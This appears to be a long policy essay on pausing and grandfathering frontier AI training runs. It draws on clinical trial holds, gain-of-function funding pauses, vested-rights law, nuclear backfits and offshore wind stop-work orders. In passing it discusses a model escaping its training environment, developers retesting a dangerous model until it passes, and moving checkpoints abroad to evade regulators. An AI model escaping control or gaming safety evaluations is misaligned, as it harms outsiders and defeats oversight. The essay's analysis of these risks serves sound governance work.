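On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine worldwide. A British volunteer had developed a neurological condition, according to Fox (2020) in *AstraZeneca will resume its Covid-19 vaccine trial in the US*. The company called the pause voluntary and part of its standard process, in a statement reposted as *FDA Authorises Restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 Vaccine US Phase III Trial* (2020). Independent committees then examined the safety data.

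The British trial resumed on 12 September, after the UK regulator confirmed that it was safe (Health Policy Watch's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trials Resume In the UK* gives both dates). By 2 October, vaccinations had also resumed in Brazil, India, South Africa and Japan. The American trial was still on hold, and Kahn (2020) reported that some experts were asking whether the FDA's caution might deprive the country of access to a promising vaccine. The FDA reached the same conclusion as the other regulators and authorised a restart on 23 October, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020).

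The pause therefore lasted six days in Britain and 47 in the United States. The FDA eventually agreed with the others, but the extra 41 days were not necessarily wasted, because it reviewed safety data from all the trials and could have found something they had missed. But the delay had a downside, because it came during a pandemic.

AstraZeneca could stop everywhere on its own, but it needed regulators' agreement to restart. The same arrangement would suit AI quite well. OpenAI stopped voluntarily in 2026 and then decided alone when it was safe to resume. If several countries had to approve a restart, however, an AI developer could copy its checkpoint to a cluster in whichever country approved first, whereas a drug company can't move its American volunteers to Britain for a trial.

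### Stopping limits fixed in advance

Many large trials have an independent data monitoring board of experts who see the results while the trial is under way. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) advises keeping those results from the researchers, who should receive only the board's general recommendations. The board may advise stopping because the treatment clearly works or is doing harm, or because the trial has little chance of showing anything. The sponsor makes the final decision.

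Frequent looks at the data create a statistical problem. Suppose two treatments are equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If they test once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, the chance grows, as Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated:

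| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The figure would be higher, about 23% (1 − 0.95^5), if the five tests were independent, but each look at a trial includes all the earlier data.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's method uses the same stricter limit every time. Peto's allows an early stop only for an extreme result and leaves the final test at about the usual 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts out extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulates. With five equally spaced looks, the difference at look k must exceed 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance. That is 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last. In terms of probability, the limits are:

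| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 5% | 4.1% |

All three keep the total chance of a false alarm at about 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming limits are popular because the final test in a trial that runs to the end is nearly the same as it would be with no early looks. They also require few extra participants. In simulations of online experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that one early look raised the maximum sample size by between 0.4% and 3.8%.

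Researchers have to choose the method before they see any results. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an example, 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. Chance would produce a difference that large about 3.9% of the time. That is above Pocock's limit of 1.6% but within the final O'Brien–Fleming limit of 4.1%, so a researcher who chose the method afterwards could pick the one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

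Medicine was slow to adopt stopping rules. Pocock surveyed cancer trials registered in the early 1970s and found that results had already been looked at partway through 33 of 40 trials. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. AI companies are somewhat ahead, since eight of the 12 safety policies that METR compared included conditions for halting development.

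### Would the same limits work for AI models?

O'Brien–Fleming limits would be a bad choice for tests of dangerous capabilities, because they make an early alarm almost impossible. In a trial, they are mainly meant to stop researchers from declaring too soon that a treatment works. Boards are more flexible about harm. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat that stopped after 557 of a planned 1,650 participants because of signs of liver damage. The trial had no formal limits for stopping early for benefit, and the decision to stop came from weighing the harm against the drug's possible benefit.

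Suppose the developer of the example run tests a dangerous checkpoint, and that dangerous models score on average 2.5 standard errors above safe ones. The developer would detect the danger 71% of the time using the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors, and 2% of the time using the first O'Brien–Fleming limit of 4.56.

The strict limit would save very little money. A safe model has a 2.5% chance of scoring above 1.96 by luck (the other half of the 5% covers unusually low scores). If a false alarm stops the cluster for three days and costs $14.4 million, removing that risk saves $360,000 on average. If a possible accident would cost $1 billion, the strict limit makes sense only if there is less than about a one in 1,900 chance that the checkpoint is dangerous and would cause the accident if missed.

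Training also differs from a trial because the model changes between reviews, while a trial's reviews all test the same drug with more data each time. An alarm at the fifth review, on day 80, may therefore be genuine even after four clean results. Correcting for the earlier reviews as if they had all tested the same model would hide the change that testers want to find.

False alarms could still be a nuisance. If testers run 20 unrelated tests at each review, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a safe model will set off at least one false alarm in 40% of reviews. Staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The obvious solution is to retest with new tasks. This takes hours or days with a model, whereas a clinical trial would need new patients. The second test should be larger than the first, because two tests that each catch a dangerous model 71% of the time will both catch it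 only half the time. The developer should keep extra precautions in place until the retest is done, as OpenAI did with Astra.

A developer may be more tempted to repeat a test that the model has failed. A dangerous model with a 20% chance of passing a test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. This is the reverse of the trial statisticians' problem, because here the result the developer wants is a pass. Rules set in advance should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to report all of them.

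### When the rules change during a trial

The EU gave existing trials three years to move to its Clinical Trials Regulation. Lawmakers adopted it in 2014 to replace separate national applications with a single one, but it did not apply until 31 January 2022, largely because the online portal it depended on was not ready. Sponsors could start trials under the old rules for one more year. Any trial still active in the EU after 30 January 2025 had to have moved to the new rules.

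Sponsors had to submit each continuing trial through the portal to move it to the new rules. If a trial had used different versions of its plan in different countries, the sponsor had to produce a common version. Approval could take up to 106 days, so a sponsor that wanted to be sure of meeting the deadline had to apply by 16 October 2024, about two years and eight months into the three-year transition.

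The United States revised the Common Rule, which protects people in federally funded research, and after two postponements required institutions to comply from 21 January 2019. Studies approved before that date stayed under the old rule by default until they ended, although an institution could move them to the new one. Some institutions had good reason to do so, because the revised rule ended yearly reviews for many low-risk studies. Institutions that left older studies under the old rule had to apply both rules at once, possibly for many years.

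Medical trials can last much longer than three years, so the EU's three-year deadline forced many of them to change while they were under way. A frontier training run would end before such a deadline. If a new law takes effect on day 45 of the example run, any transition period longer than 55 days lets the run finish under the old rules. To affect the rest of the run, a regulator would have to set a deadline only weeks away, and few developers could redesign their safety measures that quickly.

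### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, often to find out how it might evolve in nature. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier to spread through the air.

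Work already in progress under federal contracts stopped, while scientists with grants were asked to pause voluntarily, according to answers the U.S. Government (2014) published that November. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists leading them. Discover puts the final number at 21.

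The pause did not cover computer modelling or, in most cases, tests on natural viruses. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21 projects. The original list may have been too broad, or the exemption too easy to get, and probably both are partly true.

The government expected to finish a review in six months and write a new policy in three more. The pause lasted 38 months. NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). *Research Reviews*, from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, explains that two projects used their money for other work during the pause and were approved to restart only in 2019, with changes to reduce the risk.

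The FDA's procedure has a time limit that starts when the sponsor answers. The 2014 pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, and there was no consequence if the government was late. Scientists could not speed up the process and could only ask for an exemption.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a new policy. The order came a day before a 2024 policy was due to take effect. Research institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

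NIH's infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under the order, then cut the list to those it judged really dangerous. NIH's leaders called this inappropriate and told staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause, in a statement OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also says all 40 would stay suspended under the new policy, more than a year after the pause began.

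The White House approved that policy on 20 July 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), and it was due to take effect in mid-November (Infection Control Today, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment and sends doubtful cases to an independent review body. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, has doubts about the wording and says in the article on 虎嗅网 that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict.

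An official told to pause all "dangerous" training runs would face much the same problem as the NIH staff. The official would risk little by listing too many runs, but leaving out one that later caused harm could end their career. A halt order for AI should therefore define its scope by criteria people can check, such as whether a model has tools and internet access, and give each developer a quick way to show that its run does not belong on the list.

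### What carries over to AI training

The FDA's most useful power may be its review of a trial plan before the trial begins. The sponsor has to submit the plan, and the FDA can object while it is still easy to change. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (June 2026) proposed a pilot in which companies would build their applications gradually, with help from research institutions, to reduce the need for holds. The notice the EU requires for large AI models comes too late for a review of this kind to finish before training starts. For the example run, the notice was due 16 days before training started, so a 30-day review would end two weeks into the run.

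Partial holds carry over well to AI training. OpenAI's July 2026 stop was essentially a partial hold, since it covered jobs in which models could reach the internet and let other work continue. Written conditions for restarting and a deadline for the regulator's answer would also be easy to copy, but 30 days is probably too long to hold an AI run unless the danger is serious.

Suddenly stopping a clinical trial can harm patients, some of whom may be getting better on the drug. Stopping a training run is simpler in this respect, because there are no patients to harm and a checkpoint can be stored without getting worse.

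The people at risk are also different. Trial volunteers have agreed to take part, and doctors monitor them, so if a drug is harmful, the first few cases can lead to a hold before many people have taken it. A model that breaks out of its training environment could harm strangers who never agreed to the risk, possibly many at once. These differences are a reason to accept more false alarms in AI than the FDA would in an ordinary drug trial. Virus research is closer to AI because a laboratory leak also puts outsiders at risk.

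The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. When the FDA stops one company's trial, a rival may reach the market first, but the rival's drug still has to pass its own trials. If a government stops one AI developer, another may build a model with the same dangerous ability without any review. The 2014 pause was similarly limited, because it applied only to federal money and the government could only encourage scientists with other funding to join. The 2026 policy still doesn't control privately funded research, because that would require a new law from Congress. Frontier AI is almost entirely private, so a pause that worked only through public funding would miss nearly all of it.

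## When may a builder finish under the old rules?

In most American states, a builder may finish a project under the old rules after getting a valid permit and spending a substantial amount in good-faith reliance on it. Washington State protects builders earlier, from the day they file a complete application. AI developers have neither a permit nor an application, because no law requires official approval before training starts. The developer of the example run would therefore get little help from construction law on day 45, even though it has already spent $216 million.

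### What gives a builder a vested right

A vested right is a builder's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force at an earlier date. Mosk (1976), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Avco Community Developers, Inc. v. South Coast Regional Com*, states the majority test. The builder must have done substantial work and taken on substantial liabilities "in good faith reliance upon a permit issued by the government". After that, a new zoning law cannot forbid what the permit allows.

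The good-faith condition is meant to exclude a builder who hears that the rules are about to change and hurries to pour the foundations. The spending condition is harder to apply because courts have no agreed figure for "substantial". A builder may not know whether it has a vested right until a judge decides.

Washington's rule avoids that problem by requiring officials to judge a complete application under the rules in force on the day the builder files it. The state's supreme court adopted the rule in 1954, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* (1987), and the legislature then wrote it into statute. The protection is strong enough that the developer in *Town of Woodway v. Snohomish County* kept its rights even though the county's plans later turned out to break the state's environmental law (Owens, 2014).

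However, the builder has to file the right type of application. Cox (2014), in *Potala Village Kirkland, LLC v. City of Kirkland*, ruled against a developer that had applied for a shoreline permit but not a building permit before the city changed its zoning. *The Quest for the Best Test to Vest*, a law review article from 2000, calls Washington's rule superior to the others. The rule is easier to apply, but it lets a builder secure the right to build under the old rules by filing paperwork, before spending much on the project.

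### Two million dollars and no building permit

Avco, a property company, was developing a planned community of nearly 8,000 acres in Orange County, California. From 1 February 1973, a new state law required anyone building near the coast to get a permit from a coastal commission. Avco had already subdivided and begun grading 74 acres inside the coastal zone, and had started on storm drains, streets and utilities there, all with the county's approval. It had spent $2,082,070 and owed another $740,468. The delay was costing it about $7,100 a day.

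But Avco had no building permits, because the county issued them only after grading was complete and Avco had not finished grading. The trial judge thought fairness favoured the company but ruled against it, and the California Supreme Court upheld the ruling.

The court's main reason was that the county had never approved any particular buildings. The county did not know how tall they would be or how many apartments they would contain. Avco had a detailed model of the development but had not shown it to the county. The court held that a government that approves grading makes no promise about what the owner may later build. It also worried that if grading and streets were enough, an owner could prepare a site, leave it empty for decades and then build under rules that no longer applied to anyone else.

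But in *San Diego Coast Regional Commission v. See The Sea* (1973), the California Supreme Court exempted from the same coastal law a company that had a building permit and had done substantial work before the law took effect.

Avco also argued that officials had promised to let it build. It had sold the county 11 acres of beach for much less than market value, and said the right to develop the tract was part of the bargain. The court doubted that officials had made such a promise and said it would be unenforceable anyway, because a government cannot contract away its power to regulate. In 1979, California's legislature responded by letting cities and counties sign development agreements, which fix the rules for a named project in advance.

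### Training without a permit

The developer of the example run is in much the same position as Avco, though with far more money at stake. It may have building permits for the data centre, but those protect only the centre's construction, not the training run. California's courts had already drawn this distinction in *Spindler Realty v. Monning* (1966), where a builder had a vested right to finish grading its land but no right to build the apartments it had planned there.

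The EU's notice for large models is the nearest equivalent to a permit application. If a court applied Washington's rule to it, the rules for the example run would be fixed 16 days before training began. But a developer sending the notice isn't asking for approval, and an estimate of compute is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. The European Commission would know about as little about the finished model as Orange County knew about Avco's buildings. A company's own safety case has a different weakness, because a private approval cannot bind the government.

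An AI developer can reasonably reply that Avco lacked a permit the law required, whereas the developer may have complied fully with the law. In *See The Sea*, the court thought it would be unjust to penalise builders who had relied on the absence of a permit requirement in the months before the coastal law took effect. But a city or county had approved those builders' plans, which established what they were entitled to finish. A training run has no approved plan of this kind. If a developer planned to train for 100 days but to continue to day 150 if the results were good, a judge would have to decide whether it had a right to complete 100 days or 150.

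A legislature could fill the gap by choosing a date. It could let developers file a training plan that sets out the compute, stages and safeguards, and protect only the run described in the plan. If a developer extended the run, the new rules would apply to the extension. In another version, modeled on California's development agreements, the developer would offer stronger safeguards than the law requires in return for stable rules until the run ends.

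### The dam that was almost finished

An unfinished project has no protection from a later statute that clearly covers it, even if very little work remains. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973, a zoologist found a small fish called the snail darter in the river behind it, and a few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. The Act required federal agencies to make sure their actions did not threaten the survival of an endangered species. Filling the reservoir would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat.

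In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on it and had kept funding it after the fish was found. The court held that the Act made no exception for projects already under way. TVA had not yet closed the gates or filled the reservoir, and the Act covered those steps. The appeals court had said it was irrelevant whether a dam was 50% or 90% complete.

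Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. In January 1979, the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico. Its members found that the dam's benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. That is the right comparison, since the money already spent was gone either way. That September, Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill, and TVA filled the reservoir in November. Biologists later found the fish in other streams.

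TVA was part of the government, so it could not claim the property rights of a private builder. The case is still a useful warning to AI developers, because the judges applied the statute as written and left exceptions to Congress. If a law forbade training a certain kind of model, a court might well stop the example run on day 95 as readily as on day 5. A developer that wanted an exception would need the legislature to include one in the law or grant one later.

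### Nuclear plants redesigned during construction

American nuclear regulators repeatedly changed the rules for unfinished plants in the 1970s. A utility got a construction permit on the basis of a preliminary design, and regulators reviewed the final design years later, when the utility applied for a licence to operate the plant. Construction could therefore start before regulators had settled the requirements for the finished plant.

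New requirements often followed accidents. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled safety equipment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required better separation and protection of cables. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year and ordered a long list of changes. Builders had to alter drawings and sometimes tear out finished work.

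In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, the Congressional Budget Office (2008) compared forecast and actual construction costs for 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. On average, the actual cost was about three times the forecast. Reactors finished in the early 1970s typically took five to seven years to build, while many of those finished in the mid-1980s took more than ten.

Rule changes were only part of the cause. Utilities also managed some projects badly, paid high interest rates and slowed construction when demand for electricity grew less than they had expected. Komanoff (1981) found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* that the cost per unit of nuclear capacity, after inflation, rose 142% between plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978. The same measure rose 68% for coal plants, which had new pollution rules of their own. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a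 supporter of nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulation over roughly the same period increased the steel in a plant by 41% and the cable by 36%. Those estimates cover both plants designed under the new rules and plants that builders had to change, so they do not isolate the cost of redesign.

The NRC eventually limited its own power to change the rules for existing plants. Its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, dates from 1970, but the agency gave it real force in 1985 and reissued it in 1988 after losing a court case. A backfit is a change to a plant, its design or its procedures that results from a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Under the 1988 version, the NRC generally must show that the change would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public, and that this increase justifies the cost. The rule protects newer plants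 from the date the NRC issues their construction permits.

The cost test does not apply when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or to bring a plant into line with rules it already had to follow. A court struck down the 1985 version because it let the NRC weigh costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. Critics say the rule makes old plants too hard to improve. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, for example, NRC staff recommended filtered vents for some American reactors, but the commissioners declined to require them.

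This test would suit AI training quite well. Suppose a law that takes effect on day 45 requires a more secure environment for reinforcement learning, which starts on day 80. The developer has five weeks to prepare it while pretraining continues, so the cost is modest and the gain in safety could be large. A law that required complete records for every piece of training data might force the developer to start again and lose $216 million of computing, and it would fail the test if the only benefit were tidier records. The benefit of a rule is harder to measure for AI than for nuclear plants, where engineers have decades of data about pumps and valves, because estimates of the risk from a new model vary enormously.

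### Stop-work orders at sea

Even a builder with every permit may have to stop. Revolution Wind, a $6.2 billion wind farm off Rhode Island and Connecticut, took more than nine years to get its permits (Gallucci, 2026, *Trump goes after an offshore wind farm that’s already up and running*). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which manages wind leases in federal waters, ordered work at sea to stop on 22 August 2025, when the project was about 80% complete.

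BOEM's *Director’s Order* (2025), little more than a page long, forbids work on Revolution Wind until the bureau has finished a review, for which it sets no date. It cites national security concerns without specifying them. Judge Royce Lamberth let construction resume a month later. Canary Media's *Revolution Wind’s stop-work order has been lifted. What happens next?* reports that he found BOEM had halted the project without "any factual findings".

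On 22 December, BOEM suspended all five wind farms then under construction in federal waters. It relied on a regulation that permits suspensions of 90 days, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in US Courts* (2026), and cited a classified military report about interference with radar. All five developers sued, and all five won preliminary injunctions, which let them continue building while the cases went on. The dates come from Greenberg Traurig's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders For Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026), and the last column shows what an equally long halt would cost the example run if its chips stood idle:

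| Wind farm | Injunction | Days after the order | Same delay for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 12 January 2026 | 21 | $101 million |
| Empire Wind | 15 January | 24 | $115 million |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | 16 January | 25 | $120 million |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 27 January | 36 | $173 million |
| Sunrise Wind | 2 February | 42 | $202 million |

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* (2026) attributes the developers' wins to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions by federal agencies. The wins did not rest on vested rights. Lamberth read the classified report and was not persuaded. BOEM had waited a month before acting on it and had not explained why the risk required a complete stop. The interior secretary had also criticised wind farms for reasons unrelated to national security. Lamberth said the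 stated reason "may have been pre-textual", as quoted in Storrow's *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind* (2026).

The work already done still helped the developers, because courts consider the harm a delay would cause when deciding on an injunction. Revolution Wind's contract for an installation ship was about to expire, and such ships are scarce (E&E News, *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects*). Sunrise Wind was only about 45% complete but had spent $7 billion, and its lawyer said cancelling it would cost more than $8 billion (Tamborrino 2026, *Trump hit with 5th straight loss in offshore wind fight*).

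An AI developer could use the same arguments against an order as vague as BOEM's. It would have more trouble with an export-control order, which Congress has largely exempted from this kind of review, or with an order that gave good reasons. A halt would also cost the developer a larger share of its project. According to E&E News, Revolution Wind's first halt cost $100 million and its second cost $1.5 million a day. Together they lasted 52 days and cost roughly $130 million, or 2% of the project's cost. If the example cluster stood idle that long, the developer would lose $250 million, about half the cost of the run.

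The government let the final deadline to appeal the injunctions against the December orders pass, Canary Media reports. *Ørsted’s Revolution Wind Reaches Full Operations After Trump Administration Shutdowns* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Revolution Wind reached full commercial operation in October 2026. Vineyard Wind is also complete, and Sunrise Wind should be fully operational in the second half of 2027.

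Revolution Wind's legal position is still not secure. On 9 October, the Interior Department asked Lamberth's court to send back the department's 2023 approval of the project for reconsideration. The request had no immediate effect on the wind farm, and the dispute could last into early 2027.

Projects that had not reached construction did much worse, although the courts never said that a half-built wind farm had a right to be finished. BloombergNEF, a research firm, once expected the United States to build 39 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2035. It now expects 5.9 gigawatts, roughly the capacity of the projects that were complete or under construction when President Trump took office (Gallucci, 2026, *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*).

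### When would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property, but the owner usually has to pass a difficult test. It comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower of more than 50 storeys above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court held that the city owed the owner nothing. It considered:

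- the economic effect on the owner
- how far the rule interfered with expectations on which the owner had based its investment
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembled a physical seizure or a general rule for the public good

Suppose a new law permanently stops the example run on day 80, when pretraining has just ended, and bars the developer from using or selling the model. By then the developer has spent $384 million.

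The economic effect depends on what the court counts as the property. Under *Penn Central*, the court looks at the whole property, not just the part the owner can no longer use. If the property is the cluster, and we assume its chips and buildings are worth $4 billion, the developer has lost less than 10%. It can use the chips for something else, much as the railway could keep using its station. If the property is the model alone, the loss is almost total. In older cases, owners lost even though their land had fallen in value by 75% or 87.5%, so the developer would probably need the court to consider the model separately to win.

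In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economic use of land is a taking in most cases. But the court added that owners of other property should know that new rules might make it worthless, and model weights are much more like that kind of property than like land.

It would also be hard for the developer to rely on its expectations. The AI industry has warned for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, and Amodei has asked Congress for a power to block risky training, so a developer could hardly say that a halt was unimaginable. It would have a better argument if an official had reviewed the training plan and given a written assurance. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company had a reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it gave the government while a statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data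 it gave in other years.

The character of the government's action could decide a close case. A general law against a serious danger is the least likely to require payment, particularly if the model had already attacked somebody's computers. An order based on a mistake and aimed at one company would be easier to challenge. If the government took the weights to use them itself, it would very probably have to pay, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court applied the stricter rule for physical seizures to personal property, in that case raisins.

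The developer would probably get nothing for a run stopped by a general safety law, and its claim would be even weaker if the halt were temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking and said courts should apply the *Penn Central* test. The developer could answer that land keeps its value during a ban, whereas after a few months a half-trained model may offer no advantage over starting again. That is a good argument for treating a long pause as a permanent loss, but no court has yet had to consider it.

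A government can also choose to pay when the Constitution does not require it. By August 2026, the Trump administration had agreed to spend nearly $4 billion on settlements with companies that gave up offshore wind projects (McDermott, 2026, *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases*). TotalEnergies got back $133 million for one lease and $795 million for another. The money came from a federal fund for settling legal claims (Rep. Huffman's office, *Trump’s $1B deal sinking offshore wind draws legal scrutiny*). Critics in Congress objected that there was no lawsuit to settle and that the offshore leasing law has its own compensation formula for cancelled leases (IBTimes UK, *Trump Pays Energy Firms £1.4B in Taxpayer Cash*).

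An AI law could set a narrower compensation formula in advance. If a court later found that a 12-day halt was unjustified, for example, the government might repay the cost of the idle chips, up to $57.6 million. Repaying the full $384 million whenever officials stopped a run on day 80 would be a mistake, because it could make officials reluctant to stop a dangerous run and would give developers another reason to start early.

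### How a model differs from a building

Letting a builder finish under old rules can leave people with a weak design for 50 years. The effects of exempting the example training run may not last as long, because the run needs only 55 more days and a newer model will probably replace the result within months. But a dangerous model can be harder to fix than a dangerous building. A city knows where an exempt building is and can order repairs, whereas nobody can recall every copy of an exempt model once thieves have copied it or the developer has published its weights.

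Progress is also easier to judge on a building site than in a training run. An inspector can count turbines, and Lamberth knew that 58 of Revolution Wind's 65 were standing when he lifted the second order. On day 80, the example run has done 80% of its computation, but the model may have few of the dangerous skills it will learn in reinforcement learning. The share of the work completed shows how much the developer would lose from a halt, but it is not much use for judging how much danger remains.

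Nuclear builders and AI developers also differ in how much work they would have to redo to meet a new rule. A nuclear builder might have to break up concrete to move a cable, but an AI developer can often add tests, strengthen security or restrict a model's tools without repeating any training. It therefore has little reason to keep the old rules on those matters. It has a much stronger case for keeping them when a new rule concerns the training data or the model's architecture, which it chose before training began and may be unable to change without starting again.

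## Does grandfathering encourage a rush to start?

Grandfathering encourages a rush when a project must begin before a set date to qualify and the exemption is worth more than the rush costs. Truck buyers and landowners have hurried to beat new rules, although researchers disagree about how many did. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer starting a run or releasing a model early to escape a rule, but the incentive can be large. In the example below, a developer that starts 60 days early gains $40 million if the law exempts runs already under way, but loses money if it exempts only finished or released models.

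### Why exempt existing work at all?

When Congress imposed new pollution controls on power plants in 1977, it exempted existing plants. According to Hsu (2006), supporters argued that a democratic government does not change the rules in the middle of the game, and that a sudden change would discourage investment. They also pointed out that installing pollution controls during construction is cheaper than adding them later. This last argument applies well to training data, which is much easier for a developer to document before a run than afterwards.

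*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, by the economist Steven Shavell, gives another reason for grandfathering. Someone who complied with the old rule has already produced some of the benefit, so switching to the new rule adds only the difference between the two, but adjusting still costs money. If a developer's existing security would stop 90% of thefts and the new standard would stop 92%, rebuilding the cluster halfway through a run may not be worth the expense.

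Exemptions also help laws pass. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist, explains in Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation* that strict standards for new plants let legislators put most of the burden on factories not yet built. Existing firms also gain, because the standards make it more expensive for competitors to enter the market. An AI law that exempted released models would similarly favour the companies that had already released them.

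In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Kaplow made the best-known case against relief such as grandfathering. Kaplow argues that the risk of a new law is much like other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market. Investors who expect an exemption have little reason to prepare for rules that are probably coming.

Suppose the developer of the example run could keep full records of its training data for $5 million. It sees a 30% chance that a new law will require such records during the run, when reconstructing them would cost $40 million. Without records, its expected cost is $12 million, so it pays the $5 million. If it expects the law to exempt runs in progress, it saves the money and doesn't keep the records.

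This argument assumes that the new rule is good. Preparing for a pointless rule is wasteful, and a small company may be unable to insure against a legal change that would bankrupt it. But the basic point holds for AI, where developers have had years of warning that regulation was likely.

### How an exemption keeps old plants running

The exemption for old power plants lasted far longer than its drafters expected. New coal plants had to install expensive equipment that old ones did not, so owners had a reason to keep the old plants running. Varadarajan (2003), in *Billboards and Big Utilities*, reports that old sources still produced about two thirds of America's sulfur dioxide emissions and 40% of its carbon dioxide. Huber, in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, calls these plants the most notorious example of over-generous transition relief and warns that such relief can, in extreme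 cases, leave more pollution than if the law had never changed.

Under the New Source Review programme, an old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a "major modification". Companies could still make minor repairs, and in *‘Grandfathered’ Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control*, Flatt and Connolly accuse some of using that allowance to evade the law.

Tightening the test for modifications may lead owners to avoid useful improvements. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in old plants. The Bush administration tried to encourage modernisation by relaxing the rules. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) accept that this would encourage some desirable upgrades but argue that it would discourage others. They conclude that an exemption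 without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness does not justify it.

### Trucks bought before the deadline

The most detailed evidence of a rush comes from heavy trucks. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much stricter emission standards for engines from the 2007 model year. The EPA expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while industry analysts expected $7,000 to $10,000. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) used monthly American sales from 1991 to 2015 to estimate how many trucks companies would have bought without the new standards, given the state of the economy, the oil price and the season.

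The study found that companies bought about 4,450 extra trucks a month in the seven months before the standard and about 5,230 fewer a month in the seven months after it. Average sales were 14,367 a month, so the rush raised them by about 31%. The increase and the decrease roughly cancelled out, which suggests that buyers mostly changed when they bought trucks, not how many. Buyers had six years' notice, which gave them plenty of time to plan their purchases.

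The size of this rush is uncertain. The estimate fell to about 2,250 extra trucks a month when the researchers used a window of five months instead of seven, and rose to about 7,380 with a window of six. They also date the change to July 2007, whereas Heavy Duty Trucking's *2007 Truck Market* (2007) describes a rush of around 55,000 trucks in 2006. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier standard.

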